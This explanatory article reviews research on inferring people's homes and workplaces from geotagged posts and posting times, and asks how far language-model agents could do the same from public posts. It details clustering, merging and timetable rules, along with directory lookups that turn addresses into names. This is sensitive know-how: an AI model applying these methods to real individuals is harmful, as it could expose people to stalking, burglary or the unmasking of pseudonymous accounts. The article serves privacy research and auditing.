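# Inferring homes and workplaces from geotags, and what it predicts about language models that read public posts

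## What geotags are and what it means to infer a home or workplace

A geotag is location data attached to a social media post, either as exact coordinates or as a place name. Smartphones made geotags common because a phone can determine its location and add it to a post. Location privacy researchers have studied geotags for more than a decade and have found that a person's geotags, combined with the times of the posts, can reveal where that person lives and, less reliably, where they work. Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019), in *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, inferred the homes and workplaces of Twitter users in the United States down to the postal address.

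General-purpose language models (systems such as Claude or GPT, which answer questions about whatever text a user supplies) can now read a person's public posts in bulk. Most of those posts carry no coordinates, and it is an open question whether a model can infer the person's home and workplace from the words, perhaps with the pictures.

### What a post carries besides its words

Tasse, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *State of the Geotags*, distinguish two kinds of geotag. One is a pair of coordinates, a latitude and a longitude, which can identify a single building. The other is a place tag, which gives the name of a place without the author's coordinates. Place tags can name places of very different sizes. In their example, a post from the Eiffel Tower might be tagged with the tower, Paris or all of France, with or without the exact coordinates.

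According to X's *Geo objects*, an older reference for programmers who work with data from the platform (Twitter until 2023), every geotagged post has a place, and only some also have coordinates. *Geo objects* also cautions that a post tagged with a place may be about that place and not sent from it. For example, someone in Leeds can tag Lisbon in a post about a past holiday there.

A post may carry location data that its readers don't see. According to X's *How to add your location to a Post*, readers see a general label, such as a neighbourhood, while any GPS coordinates the app attached are available through the interface that X offers to other programs. Drakonakis and colleagues found that older versions of the Twitter app attached exact coordinates even when the user had chosen to tag only a city.

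Every post also has a timestamp. Ajao, Hong and Liu (2015) write in *A survey of location inference techniques on Twitter* that a post's time and time zone can narrow the author's location, but only to about a country. A timestamp is far more useful when combined with coordinates, because people tend to be at home and at work at different hours.

A photograph can also hold its own location. Cameras and phones write Exif data into the image file, which includes the time, the camera settings and often the GPS position. Some platforms remove this data on upload. Facebook and Instagram do, but they keep it in a separate database, according to *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). Many images elsewhere on the web still have it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large collection of web images assembled for machine learning, counted about 102,000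 images with GPS fields. It found a precise location in 28.6% of a random sample of 5,000 of these, so a GPS field often contains no usable position. Even without the field, what a picture shows can reveal where someone took it, as the US National Security Agency's *Limiting Location Data Exposure* (2026) points out.

### Incidental geotags

People use "check-in" services mainly to share where they are. Tasse and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social media, where the content of a post usually matters more than the location. An incidental geotag is a geotag on a post whose purpose was not to share the author's location.

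Ines, an invented author, posts a photograph of a loaf at 7:50 on a Sunday morning with the words "third attempt, finally rose", and her app adds the coordinates of her kitchen. She only meant to tell people about the bread. If she had written "made it to the top!" and tagged a lighthouse, the location would have been part of her message. A few dozen posts like the first, about her cat or a broken boiler, could together reveal her home address, which she never meant to publish.

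Ines may know that the tag is on, even if it is incidental to the post. Tasse and colleagues found that most people switch geotagging on and off deliberately, and that they tag unusual places more than routine ones. But of the 78 frequent Twitter users they surveyed, all of whom had published exact coordinates, nine did not know that their posts carried geotags, and twelve believed they were sharing only a city. An app's design can add to the confusion. On X, once a user has tagged one post, the app automatically shows a general location on the next.

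### Why the home and the workplace matter most

A geotag from a restaurant shows where someone was one evening, but a home address shows where they will probably be tonight, and a workplace where they will probably be on a weekday morning. That makes both places useful to a stalker. Drakonakis and colleagues name stalking as one physical threat and "cybercasing", the use of online location data to prepare a physical crime, as another. A burglar wants the address plus some sign that the owner is out. Eight people in the survey by Tasse and colleagues did not want the world to know when they were out, and several brought up burglary unprompted.

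For people who post under a pseudonym, the danger is that someone could use their address to find their name. Drakonakis and colleagues give the example of a repressive government that wants to know who runs an activist's account. Many people are at risk, since earlier work they cite found that 5.9% of Twitter accounts were anonymous and another 20% did not show a full name. A visit to a clinic or a place of worship may well be more sensitive than an address, but nobody can tie it to a person until they identify the account's owner, and a home address is a good way to do that.

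### Labelling and locating

Inferring a home or workplace involves two judgements. Labelling means deciding which of a person's places is the home or the workplace, and locating means deciding where that place is on the map. It is possible to get one right and the other wrong.

Suppose that Piet, also invented, is a night porter in a hospital, and that two analysts want to know where he lives. The first has only the coordinates and times of his posts. The coordinates fall into two clusters, each a group of points close enough together to count as one place, and the analyst can locate both to within a few metres. Piet posts from the hospital at two in the morning and from his flat in the afternoon. The analyst assumes that people are at home at night, and so wrongly labels the hospital as Piet's home despite having located it accurately.

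The second analyst, who has only the text of Piet's posts, can tell that he is describing his home but not where it is. Piet writes about falling into his own bed, the bakery under his window and the tram that wakes him at noon. Many streets have a bakery and a tram, and the analyst can't tell which city this one is in.

The program that Drakonakis and colleagues built labelled homes and workplaces from the times of posts and ignored their text. To check its labels, two researchers read the posts in each cluster for clues, such as a remark about having just taken a shower or about what a boss had just said. They rarely disagreed and found the job fairly straightforward. So the text was good evidence for labelling a place, but only because the coordinates had already located it.

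When a post has no coordinates, an analyst has to locate its author some other way, and a place name in the text is a poor substitute. Ajao and colleagues distinguish between the places a message mentions, the place it is about, the place its author sent it from, and the places where the author lives or often goes. Their example is a tweet containing the word "Belfast", whose author may neither live in Belfast nor have been there when posting. Names are also ambiguous ("Washington" is a state, a city and a surname). An analyst working from text can therefore reach a confident wrong answer as easily as no answer. For example, someone may post about Lisbon often because they miss it, not because they live there.

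### Granularity, precision and coverage

Whether a location answer counts as correct depends on the granularity required, meaning how specific the answer has to be. The answer that Piet lives in Belgium is correct, for example, but not specific enough to find his home. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on a scale that runs from country through province, city and district to address, and gives more credit for more specific correct answers. It also reports a simpler measure that counts any correct answer as a success, so the right city and the right street address score the same. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same system.

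A system can give a coarser location or none at all. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a model that estimates where Reddit users live from their words, the forums they post in and the hours at which they post. It first separates users in the United States from everyone else, then tries to assign the US users to a state or the District of Columbia. If the evidence for one finer label is weak, the record keeps the coarser label. If the evidence is too weak for any label, the record reads "unknown", which is called abstention.

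Abstention is the reason for keeping two measures of success apart. Precision is the share of the answers given that are correct. Coverage is the share of all the people studied for whom a correct answer is reached. Imagine a study of 200 people in which a system names a home city for 80 of them and gets 60 right. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%. Its coverage is 60/200, or 30%. The link between the two is the share of people for whom the system gives any answer, here 80/200:

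$$\text{coverage} = \text{precision} \times \text{share answered} = 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.30$$

A system that withholds the guesses it is less sure of will usually gain precision, but it cannot gain coverage. Someone judging a guess about one person needs to know the precision. To estimate how many people are exposed, a reader needs the coverage and a description of who was in the study.

Published work does not always distinguish precision from coverage. Drakonakis and colleagues report a precision of 92.2% for the homes of their most active geotaggers, but the figure is coverage, because it is the share of people whose homes the program identified (926 of 1,004). This group also published far more coordinates than most Twitter users ever did.

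### What a language model gets to read

A language model works only with what a person or program gives it. For public posts, this is mostly text. It includes the wording and hashtags, often a date, and sometimes the profile line where users can enter a location. Ajao and colleagues put the share of Twitter users who filled in that line accurately at under 14%. The platform stores coordinates in a separate field, so copying posts from a screen doesn't capture them. Even a program that collects posts directly from X receives no location field unless it requests one, according to the company's October 2026 rules for developers.

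Many models also accept images, but they normally don't receive the location stored in a photograph's file. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to using images with Claude, states that the model receives no metadata, and OpenAI says that its model doesn't process metadata. If Ines's photograph goes to such a model, the model can see the loaf, the worktop and whatever is visible through the kitchen window, but it doesn't get the GPS position unless another program has read that from the file and supplied it as text.

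The study by Peng and colleagues uses about as much information as public posts provide: captions, hashtags, posting times, images, profile pictures and the "IP region", a rough location that some platforms display based on the user's internet connection. It does not use coordinates. The task is attribute inference, which means deducing personal facts that the user did not state. A home city is one of many such facts, along with occupation and relationships.

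In the simplest setup, a language model receives one block of text and replies. It may reason at length before replying, and it can connect two posts if both are in the block, but it can use only the block and what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as web search. It can use the results of one step in the next, so it can check a guess and drop it if the check fails.

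The agent that Peng and colleagues built first skims all of a person's posts. It then proposes hypotheses, looks for evidence on each, and stops when further checking would change nothing or its budget runs out. The early steps deliberately avoid firm conclusions, because a train ticket in a photograph does not establish where anyone lives. Peng and colleagues study cross-post leakage, the exposure that arises only when clues from several posts are combined. A restaurant in one post, a work badge in another and a remark about the commute in a third might each be harmless. In principle, an agent can search for the street with the bakery and the tram, which Piet's second analyst could not do.

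Older methods inferred homes and workplaces from geotags. There are three competing views on whether language models can do the same from posts without coordinates. The first is that text is enough, because people reveal where they live and work in what they write, and a capable model can detect it. The second is that text cannot replace coordinates, because words may narrow a home to a city or region but seldom to an address. The third is that a model that can also examine photographs and look things up can find the location that the text leaves out.

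## How coordinates and posting times reveal a home or workplace

Almost every program that infers a home from coordinates works in two steps. It first groups the coordinates into clusters, which is mostly geometry. It then uses the times of the visits to label one cluster as the home, which requires assumptions about how people live. In *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data*, Verma, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found the same two assumptions throughout the literature. People are likely to be at home outside working hours, and the place where someone turns up most often, especially at night, is usually the home. Night porters and people who work from home are exceptions. Verma and colleagues still treat both assumptions as axioms, because researchers seldom know enough true addresses to learn the pattern any other way.

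To infer a workplace, the program uses the same method but looks for a place that the person visits regularly during working hours. Workplaces are much harder to infer than homes.

### Krumm's 172 drivers

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), Krumm, a researcher at Microsoft, ran an early test of the idea against known addresses. Krumm lent GPS receivers to colleagues and their adult relatives, who kept them on the dashboard for at least two weeks. Each receiver recorded its position about every six seconds, but only while the car was moving. Krumm then took the role of an attacker who has the coordinates and times of 172 drivers but not their names.

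Krumm tried four simple rules for finding the home:

- Last stop: take the last place the car reached each day, up to 3 a.m., and use the median of those places.
- Longest stay: take the median of all the points, giving each point a weight for the time until the next one.
- Largest cluster: group the places where trips ended and use the centre of the biggest group.
- Time of day: work out at which times people are most likely to be at home, and use only the points from those times.

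The last-stop rule did best, with a median error of 60.7 metres. The longest-stay and largest-cluster rules were close behind at about 67 metres. The time-of-day rule, which Krumm considered the most principled of the four, had a median error of 2.4 kilometres. A likely reason is that the receivers recorded nothing while the cars were parked, so any point from the middle of the night, when people are most likely to be at home, came from a car on the road.

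Krumm tried to identify the drivers by looking up each inferred home position in a free online directory and taking the name from the nearest listing. This gave the correct name for 9 of the 172 drivers (5.2%) using either the largest-cluster or the longest-stay rule, 8 using the last-stop rule, and 2 using the time-of-day rule.

The method got within about 60 metres of half the homes but named only 5% of the drivers, partly because the directory was poor. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses in it, only 33% of the searches returned the driver's name. Another 43% of the addresses were missing, 11% were listed under someone else, and 13% were in buildings with several households. Even a method that found every home exactly could therefore have named only about 57 of the drivers.

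The other weak point was the conversion from coordinates to a street address. The last-stop rule led to the correct address for only 22 drivers (12.8%), and no other rule did better. Address services of that time usually estimated a house number by assuming that houses were evenly spaced between two street corners. The one Krumm used assigned 1.2% of the recorded positions to the driver's own address, which seems far too low for the time people spend at home. Some drivers may also have parked some distance from their homes.

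Krumm's simple rules were good at labelling places, and most failures came from errors in locating them. A 60-metre error still allows a home to be distinguished from an office across town, but on an ordinary street it can point to a neighbour's house. Krumm expected both the directories and the address services to improve because they had many legitimate uses.

Krumm also measured how much the data had to be altered to protect the drivers. Random errors had to reach a standard deviation of 5 kilometres before the number of correct addresses fell to one or none. Smaller errors presumably failed because they tend to cancel out when someone returns to the same place many times. Deleting every point inside a circle around the home also worked, but the circle needed a radius of 2 kilometres to protect everyone.

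### From cars to posts

A receiver in a car takes readings automatically, but a geotagged post exists only when someone is awake and chooses to publish it. In *Home Location Inference from Sparse and Noisy Data* (2015), Hu, Luo and colleagues examined how this affects the usual rules for finding a home, using geotagged tweets from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided the map into 100-metre squares and tried to find the one that contained each person's home.

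The assumption that people post from home at night was the least accurate. Hu and colleagues found that when an active Twitter user posted between midnight and 7 a.m., the user was most probably not at home. People who are at home at that hour are mostly asleep, so the posts come disproportionately from those who are out. Krumm's time-of-day rule seems to have had much the same problem with parked cars.

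Choosing the place with the most posts worked better, but only for some people. The method's accuracy rose steadily with the top place's lead over the runner-up, and it reached 70% only when that lead was 50% or more, which was the case for about 40% of users. The method is much less reliable for someone who posts almost equally from a flat, a partner's flat and a favourite bar.

Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on several clues, including how often a user's last post of the day came from a place and how users moved between places. The classifier gave by far the most weight to the share of a user's posts that came from a place. At 70% precision, it gave an answer for 71% of active users in New York and 76% in the Bay Area, so it located about 50% and 53% of active users correctly. At the same precision, none of the single-clue rules they compared it with gave an answer for more than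 half the users.

Efstathiades, Antoniades and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of Key Locations based on Online Social Network Activity*, counted the number of different days on which a person posted from each place, so twelve posts from one party count only once. They ignored weekends and divided the weekday into fixed periods. They took the workplace to be the place where the person had posted on the most days between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m., and the home to be the place with the most days in the remaining hours, with extra weight for the period from 2 to 8 a.m.

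This rule found 81% of homes in the Netherlands, 68% in London and 70% in Los Angeles County. It also found the workplaces of 63% of 317 people. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the right postcode area or, for workplaces, in the right area of similar size. The average postcode area in the study had a radius of more than 2 kilometres, so an answer that gave the café next door to someone's office could still count as correct.

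### How LPAuditor finds a home and a workplace

Drakonakis and colleagues wanted the building. Much of the success of their program, LPAuditor, depended on how it formed the clusters.

LPAuditor first converted each coordinate into a postal address and grouped tweets with the same address into one cluster. This often split a single place into several clusters. Drakonakis and colleagues kept finding one large cluster with a few small ones beside it, and when they compared the times of the tweets, the clusters usually belonged to the same place. These splits can happen because phone locations are off by some metres or because address services sometimes return the house next door. People also post from the garden or while walking up to the front door.

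The program therefore merged a small cluster into a dominant neighbour if their centres were no more than 50 metres apart. It measured every distance from the centre of the dominant cluster so that a row of small clusters, each close to the next, could not link up into one "place" the length of a street.

Any such limit is a compromise. Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software*, describe the same difficulty with phone data, where too small a radius splits one residence into several clusters and too large a radius joins separate places.

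To find the home, LPAuditor used only weekend posts. It took the five clusters with posts on the most weekends and chose the one whose posts covered the widest range of hours. The reasoning is that people visit most places at particular times, such as a bar in the evening or a church on Sunday morning, but post from home over breakfast, in the middle of the afternoon and just before going to sleep. Over several months, the posts from a home fill most of the day, in a pattern Drakonakis and colleagues describe as "chaotic". They also tried using whole weeks, but that left more doubt about people who were very active in several places.

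Posts from a workplace, unlike posts from a home, should keep to certain hours. After setting the home aside, LPAuditor took the five remaining clusters with posts in the most weeks and estimated a separate timetable for each. For every day with more than one post from the cluster, it recorded the span between the first and last posts. It then kept the hours that these spans covered on more than half of the days. If someone usually posts from a place between nine and five but once posted there at seven in the morning, the timetable leaves out the hours before nine.

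The program rejected clusters whose posts often spanned more than ten hours in a day, since few people regularly work that long. From the remaining clusters, it chose the one with posts in the most weeks.

Estimating each person's working hours matters for people like Piet, because a rule with fixed office hours would mistake their home for their workplace and their workplace for their home. LPAuditor allowed for shifts that run past midnight. If Piet posts often enough from both places, it would detect that the hospital posts fall at night and the posts from the flat are spread over the rest of the day.

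### What LPAuditor found, and what the older rules found

Drakonakis and colleagues tested LPAuditor on two groups of Twitter users whose homes two researchers had identified by reading their tweets. One group came from the roughly 2% of users with the most geotagged tweets, and users in the other had between 10 and 250 each. LPAuditor found the homes of 926 of the 1,004 users in the first group (92.2%) and 969 of the 1,043 in the second (92.9%). Coverage was lower for workplaces, at 164 of 298 people in the first group (55.0%) and 53 of 92 in the second (57.6%).

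The two groups' home results are almost identical, although one group had far more data. For workplaces, the group with less data has only 92 people, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to support any comparison.

These figures are not directly comparable with Krumm's 12.8%. Krumm had the drivers' true addresses and counted an answer as wrong if the house number was wrong. Drakonakis and colleagues checked whether the program had picked the right cluster, so their 92% mainly measures how well the program labelled clusters.

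The researchers also checked the program's results for 100 randomly chosen users from outside the test groups by reading their tweets. The tweets confirmed the program's choice of home for 89 users and were inconclusive for the other 11. The workplace was right for 45, wrong for 30 and uncertain for 25. Excluding the uncertain cases, 60% of the workplaces were correct, close to the result in the main test. The "workplace" could also be a place that filled the same role in someone's week, such as the campus where a student attended classes.

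Leaving a last name off an account offered little protection. LPAuditor found the homes of 171 of the 183 people in the test groups who had done so, and the workplaces of 23. Unlike Krumm, Drakonakis and colleagues did not go on to look up names.

Drakonakis and colleagues compared their method with older ones by reimplementing the rules from earlier papers and running them on the same people. The table shows a selection of the results, with the share of each group for whom the rule found the right place.

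| Looking for | Rule | Heavy geotaggers | Lighter geotaggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Largest cluster | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Home | Most posts between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. | 72.1% | 66.4% |
| Home | Most posts between midnight and 7 a.m. | 69.3% | 54.7% |
| Home | Last place of the day | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| Home | Most days with posts outside working hours | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Home | Weighted average of positions after midnight | 0.6% | 14.7% |
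| Home | LPAuditor without merging | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Home | LPAuditor | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Workplace | Second-largest cluster | 18.5% | 22.8% |
| Workplace | Most days with posts in fixed working hours | 33.2% | 48.9% |
| Workplace | LPAuditor without merging | 32.2% | 30.4% |
| Workplace | LPAuditor | 55.0% | 57.6% |

The simplest home rule, which ignores the time of day, is about as good as any of the older ones. Krumm's best rule, the last place of the day, is one point better among the heavy geotaggers but three points worse among the lighter ones. The midnight rule does worst of the four rules that count posts or days, particularly for people with few geotags, as expected from what Hu and colleagues found about late posts. Averaging positions hardly works, because if someone posts from a flat and from a bar three kilometres away, the average position is somewhere between them, where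 the person may never have been.

### Where the improvement comes from

Drakonakis and colleagues report that LPAuditor improves on earlier home rules by between 18.9 and 91.6 percentage points. The larger figure is not very informative because it is a comparison with the averaging rule, which found only 0.6% of homes. The smaller one is a real improvement, but judging by their table, it comes mostly from merging rather than from the use of weekends and hours. Without merging, LPAuditor's home rule found 73.7% and 69.3% of homes, only about one and a half points more than picking the largest cluster. Merging added another 18.5 and 23.6 points.

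Drakonakis and colleagues ran the older rules on unmerged clusters to stay close to the original designs. This is reasonable, but it means the table compares methods that differ in both their rules and whether clusters were merged.

Some of their other figures make it possible to separate the two. For each home that LPAuditor found, they recorded how large its cluster was compared with the person's other merged clusters. The home was the largest cluster for 806 of the heavy geotaggers and 911 of the lighter ones. Picking each person's largest merged cluster, without using timestamps, would therefore have found at least 80.3% of the homes in the first group and 87.3% in the second.

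For the lighter geotaggers, merging clusters alone raises the simplest rule from 67.8% to at least 87.3%, and the weekend rule adds no more than 5.6 points. Merging therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the total gain. The weekend rule may matter more for heavy geotaggers, adding up to 12 points, perhaps because they post often from several places. But even for them, it adds hardly anything until the clusters are merged. This makes sense because the rule looks for the place with the widest range of posting hours, and a home split between clusters can have its breakfast posts at one address and its evening posts at another.

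Recalde and colleagues found something similar with GPS data from phones. Their program divides the map into a grid and picks the cell where a person spends the most time at night as their home. In their tests, cell size affected the results more than any other setting. This is modest support, because they had self-reported home coordinates for only ten volunteers.

Merging improved the results for workplaces even more, by 22.8 points among the heavy geotaggers and 27.2 among the lighter ones. Without it, LPAuditor's personal timetables did worse than the fixed-hours rule that Efstathiades and colleagues had proposed, trailing by one point for the heavy group and 18.5 for the lighter group. A timetable needs several posts from the same place, and splitting a small cluster can leave too few in any one piece.

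It is also unclear how much the personal timetables add once clusters are merged, because nobody ran the fixed-hours rule on merged clusters. Among the lighter geotaggers, LPAuditor beat the unmerged fixed-hours rule by eight people (53 against 45), and merging might well have closed that gap. A stronger argument for personal timetables than these numbers is that a fixed-hours rule can never be right about a night worker.

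### Why workplaces are harder

People in the test groups posted an average of 45% of their geotagged tweets from home and 8% from work.

Suppose that Ines, the baker of the earlier loaf, publishes 60 geotagged posts over ten weeks. She works in an office, where she seldom has time to post. She also goes to a gym and likes to tell people about it. Her posts fall into these places:

| Place | Posts | Share of posts | Weeks with a post | Hours |
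|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, her home | 27 | 45% | 10 | 7 a.m. to 1 a.m. |
| C, her gym | 8 | 13% | 6 | 7 p.m. to 9 p.m. |
| B, her office | 5 | 8% | 4 | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Twenty other places | 20 | 33% | 1 each | Various |

Any sensible rule identifies place A as Ines's home. It is the largest cluster by 19 posts. She posts from it late in the evening and early in the morning, so the night-time rules select it, and her last post of the day comes from there on more days than from any other place. On weekends she posts from it at breakfast, in the afternoon and around midnight, so LPAuditor's rule selects it too. Even if she deleted ten posts from home or made ten more from the gym, A would still rank first on most of these measures.

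With A set aside, choosing the largest remaining cluster as Ines's workplace would select the gym, which has eight posts to the office's five. Counting weeks instead of posts gives the same wrong answer, because Ines posted from the gym in six different weeks and from the office in only four.

LPAuditor's extra steps don't identify the office as Ines's workplace either. Suppose she posts on arriving at the gym at 7 p.m. and on leaving at 9 p.m. on two of her gym evenings, and posts from the office at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on one day. The program then estimates a timetable of 7 to 9 p.m. for the gym and 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. for the office. Both timetables are regular and under the ten-hour limit. Finally, the program chooses the place with posts in the most weeks, so it labels the gym as her workplace.

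A rule based on fixed office hours would correctly identify Ines's workplace once it had excluded her home, because she has no daytime posts from the gym. But it would wrongly choose the gym as the workplace of a customer who trains there at lunchtime, and it would miss the workplace of an instructor who teaches there in the evening. Using only coordinates and times, it is hard to distinguish someone who exercises every Tuesday evening from someone who works every Tuesday evening.

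Whether a program finds Ines's workplace also depends on a handful of posts, whereas for her home it has many more than it needs. LPAuditor would have chosen the right workplace if she had posted from the office in three additional weeks. Drakonakis and colleagues similarly explain their results by noting that people tweet less at work, and that other places they visit often, such as gyms, restaurants and coffee shops, can have similar patterns.

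Workplaces, unlike homes, have no predictable rank by cluster size. Of the 164 workplaces that LPAuditor found among heavy geotaggers, 79 were the person's second-largest cluster, 78 were the third-largest or smaller, and seven were the largest.

Splitting a home into two clusters can also make a workplace harder to find. Suppose position errors put 17 of Ines's home posts at her own address and 10 at the house next door. The largest cluster is still her home, but the second-largest is now her neighbour's house, which pushes the gym to third and the office to fourth. In the study, picking the second-largest unmerged cluster found 18.5% of workplaces among heavy geotaggers and 22.8% among lighter ones. Based on the ranks, the same rule would have found at least 26.5% and 33.7% after merging.

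### Whether denser data would close the gap

Workplaces are hard to find partly because people don't post from them. A phone that records its position all day helps a good deal but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, de Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025) tested a program called HoWDe on smartphone location records. In their larger data set, people had reported their own homes or workplaces. HoWDe identifies homes by comparing the share of recorded night hours spent at each place, and workplaces mainly by the share of weekdays with a visit. It can also abstain when the records have too many gaps or no place stands out.

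With strict settings, HoWDe was right about 97.3% of the homes and 88.1% of the workplaces it named. But it gave no answer in almost 40% of cases for either. Looser settings lowered the precision to 92.9% for homes and 83.8% for workplaces, while the share without an answer fell to 4.3% and 20.6%. The coverage with these looser settings is:

$$\text{homes: } 0.929 \times 0.957 \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{workplaces: } 0.838 \times 0.794 \approx 0.67$$

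The strict settings, for all their precision, have a coverage of only about 60% for homes and 53% for workplaces. (These are shares of the weeks for which someone had reported a home or workplace, and one person could contribute several weeks.)

The gap in accuracy between homes and workplaces is narrower than LPAuditor's but still wide. It is even clearer with two older rules that de Sojo and colleagues ran on the same records. Of the homes identified by these rules, 82% and 79% were correct, compared with only 60% and 40% of the workplaces.

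This is partly because people are less regular about work. In these records, the chance of finding someone at home between midnight and 6 a.m. was about 75%, and at work between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on a weekday only about 50%. Individuals also varied a lot from day to day, and most did not keep to a single pattern.

Geotagged posts have this irregularity and also long gaps. Verma and colleagues compared home-finding methods and concluded that the continuity of the data matters more than the amount. They describe social media data as usually sparse in both space and time. For a home, years of scattered posts can make up for the gaps, because the same place recurs at every hour. The signal for a workplace is much weaker. Even with data from phones that recorded people's movements throughout the day, HoWDe missed or misidentified about a third of workplaces under its looser settings.

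## How many people publish enough coordinates

LPAuditor found the homes of more than nine in ten people in its test groups, but everyone in those groups had published at least ten tweets with coordinates, some of them from home. How many people are exposed overall depends on how many geotagged posts it takes to find a home and how many people publish that many. A handful can be enough, but few posts written today have coordinates. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, whose apps stopped attaching coordinates to most geotagged posts in 2015.

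### What eight posts can reveal

In 2016, MIT News' *We know where you live* reported that the location stamps on as few as eight tweets from a single day could reveal someone's home and work addresses. *I Know Where You Live* (2016), by Liccardi, Abdul-Rahman and Chen, describes the experiment behind that figure, which tested something narrower.

Volunteers in the Boston area contributed three weeks of geotagged tweets, then labelled their own locations as home, work, leisure or transport. Forty-five people in England who didn't know Boston were then shown data from 27 of the volunteers, either as pins on a map or as a table of coordinates, street names and times. These judges never saw the text of the tweets. Each question marked one point, and the judge had to say which of the four types it was or answer "don't know".

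The judges correctly identified homes 58% of the time and workplaces 69% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four types. With five days of data instead of one, they correctly identified more than 85% of workplaces, according to MIT News. They had no special software or training, so identifying someone's home and workplace from a map evidently takes little skill.

The experiment had no eight-post condition. Judging by Liccardi and colleagues' counts for each volunteer, the one-day sets held 5 to 14 points, with a median of 11, and the five-day sets held 30 to 63. The volunteers were very active geotaggers. Eight posts spread over a year may each come from a different restaurant, so they may not trace a route from home to work and back as eight posts from one busy day do.

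The judges also only had to label a point already marked on the map. Shown the office of Ines, the invented baker, a judge would have had to recognise it as an office, whereas LPAuditor would have had to select it from all the places she posted from, including her gym. This is probably one reason why workplaces were easier to identify than homes here but harder for LPAuditor. Another is that the data covered only weekdays, and 14 of the 27 volunteers posted more from work than from home in the five-day sets.

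The accuracy figures for homes come from only seven people and those for workplaces from six, because each volunteer supplied only one type of place for the judges to identify. The researchers also picked places that a volunteer had visited at similar times in each period, which favours people with regular habits. We can reasonably conclude that about ten points from one day can be enough to recognise a home or workplace, but the experiment can't show how often they would be.

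### Locating a home and singling out a person

Discussions of location privacy often include an even smaller number: four points, each an approximate place and time. That was enough to distinguish 95% of 1.5 million people in a 2013 study of phone records by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, according to a summary by Drakonakis and colleagues. This is called singling out, and it is a different task from finding a home.

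Suppose a phone company releases its customers' movements without their names, and a colleague of Ines knows four places she was last month and roughly when. If only one record matches all four, it must be hers, and the colleague can read the rest of it. None of the four places has to be her home. A program looking for her home needs the same place to come up repeatedly, so four scattered points would be useless to it.

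The 95% figure also depends on the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone Location Data* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen. But a larger population doesn't offer much protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that people remain easy to single out in data on whole countries, even when positions are accurate only to about a square kilometre and times to an hour.

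Knowing where someone lives and works can be enough to single them out. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge (2009) used US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers in 42 states to count how many people share the same pair of home and work areas. The data were synthetic, generated by the Bureau to preserve real commuting patterns without exposing real workers. Three separately generated versions gave nearly identical results.

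| Area known for both home and work | Median number of workers sharing the pair | Number for the most exposed 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Census block (in cities, usually one city block) | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract (roughly a ZIP code area) | 21 | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 92 or fewer |

At the level of a city block, most American workers are the only person with their combination of home and workplace. Even at the level of a tract, where about 1,600 workers live on average, a quarter of workers share their combination with at most four others. The combination is revealing because people who live near each other work in many different places. About 94% of workers live in one tract and work in another.

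To name someone from a unique pair of places, an analyst needs a directory that connects the pair to a person. Golle and Partridge assume, as a precaution, that one exists. Krumm used an online directory that returned the right name for only a third of the drivers' true addresses, so this step could fail in 2007. But Golle and Partridge's result means an analyst can do a lot of damage without an exact address. If someone's posts reveal the neighbourhoods where they live and work, the analyst may have only about twenty candidates left, and a first name or an occupation could identify the person.

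### How many Twitter users were exposed

The best count of people who publish enough coordinates comes from the data that Drakonakis and colleagues gathered for LPAuditor. In November 2016 they collected tweets from within a rectangle covering the mainland United States, then downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each author. They kept only tweets from Twitter's official apps and Foursquare, a check-in service. Of the 290,162 users who remained, 87,114 (30%) had published exact coordinates at least once.

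That share is probably too high for Twitter users in general. A search by position can only return tweets with a location attached, so everyone in the sample had apparently used some kind of geotag.

Many of the exposed users had also published very little. About 8% of the sample had fewer than ten tweets with coordinates, 15.6% had between 10 and 250, and the remaining 6.5% had more. The groups on which the researchers tested LPAuditor came from the 22% with at least ten. If the program did as well on all of these people as it did in the tests, it would find the homes of about a fifth of the sample:

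$$0.22 \times 0.92 \approx 0.20$$

The same calculation for workplaces gives about 12%. Both figures are better read as upper limits, because the test groups included only people whose homes or workplaces the researchers had already identified from their tweets. Someone with thirty geotagged tweets, all from concerts, counts towards the 22%, but the program couldn't find their home from those tweets.

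The size of the sample would not have been much of an obstacle, because an ordinary desktop computer running LPAuditor took less than a minute to download and analyse a typical user's tweets.

### The change of April 2015

Most of these people did not mean to publish coordinates. From about August 2010, Twitter's own apps added the phone's exact position to a tweet even when its author had tagged only a city. Drakonakis and colleagues found coordinates in 99.9% of tweets with city-level tags posted before April 2015. That month, Twitter released new versions of its apps that required users to opt in to sharing coordinates for each tweet.

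The coordinates never appeared in the app or on the website, but Twitter did disclose the practice in its help pages. In March 2015, its *FAQs about adding location to your Tweets* warned that the precise location might be more specific than the label a user had chosen. In 2014, Twitter was also advising outside developers to publish only a place name by default and to ask users again before adding coordinates, a standard its own apps didn't meet. After LPAuditor's results came out, a Twitter employee replied that sharing a location had always been voluntary, according to an article that MacSurfer reposted. Adding the tag was voluntary, but a user who tagged Chicago had not chosen to publish coordinates precise enough to show their street.

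Few users chose to include coordinates once they had to choose. The share of all tweets in the sample with coordinates fell from 24.98% to 1.35% after the change.

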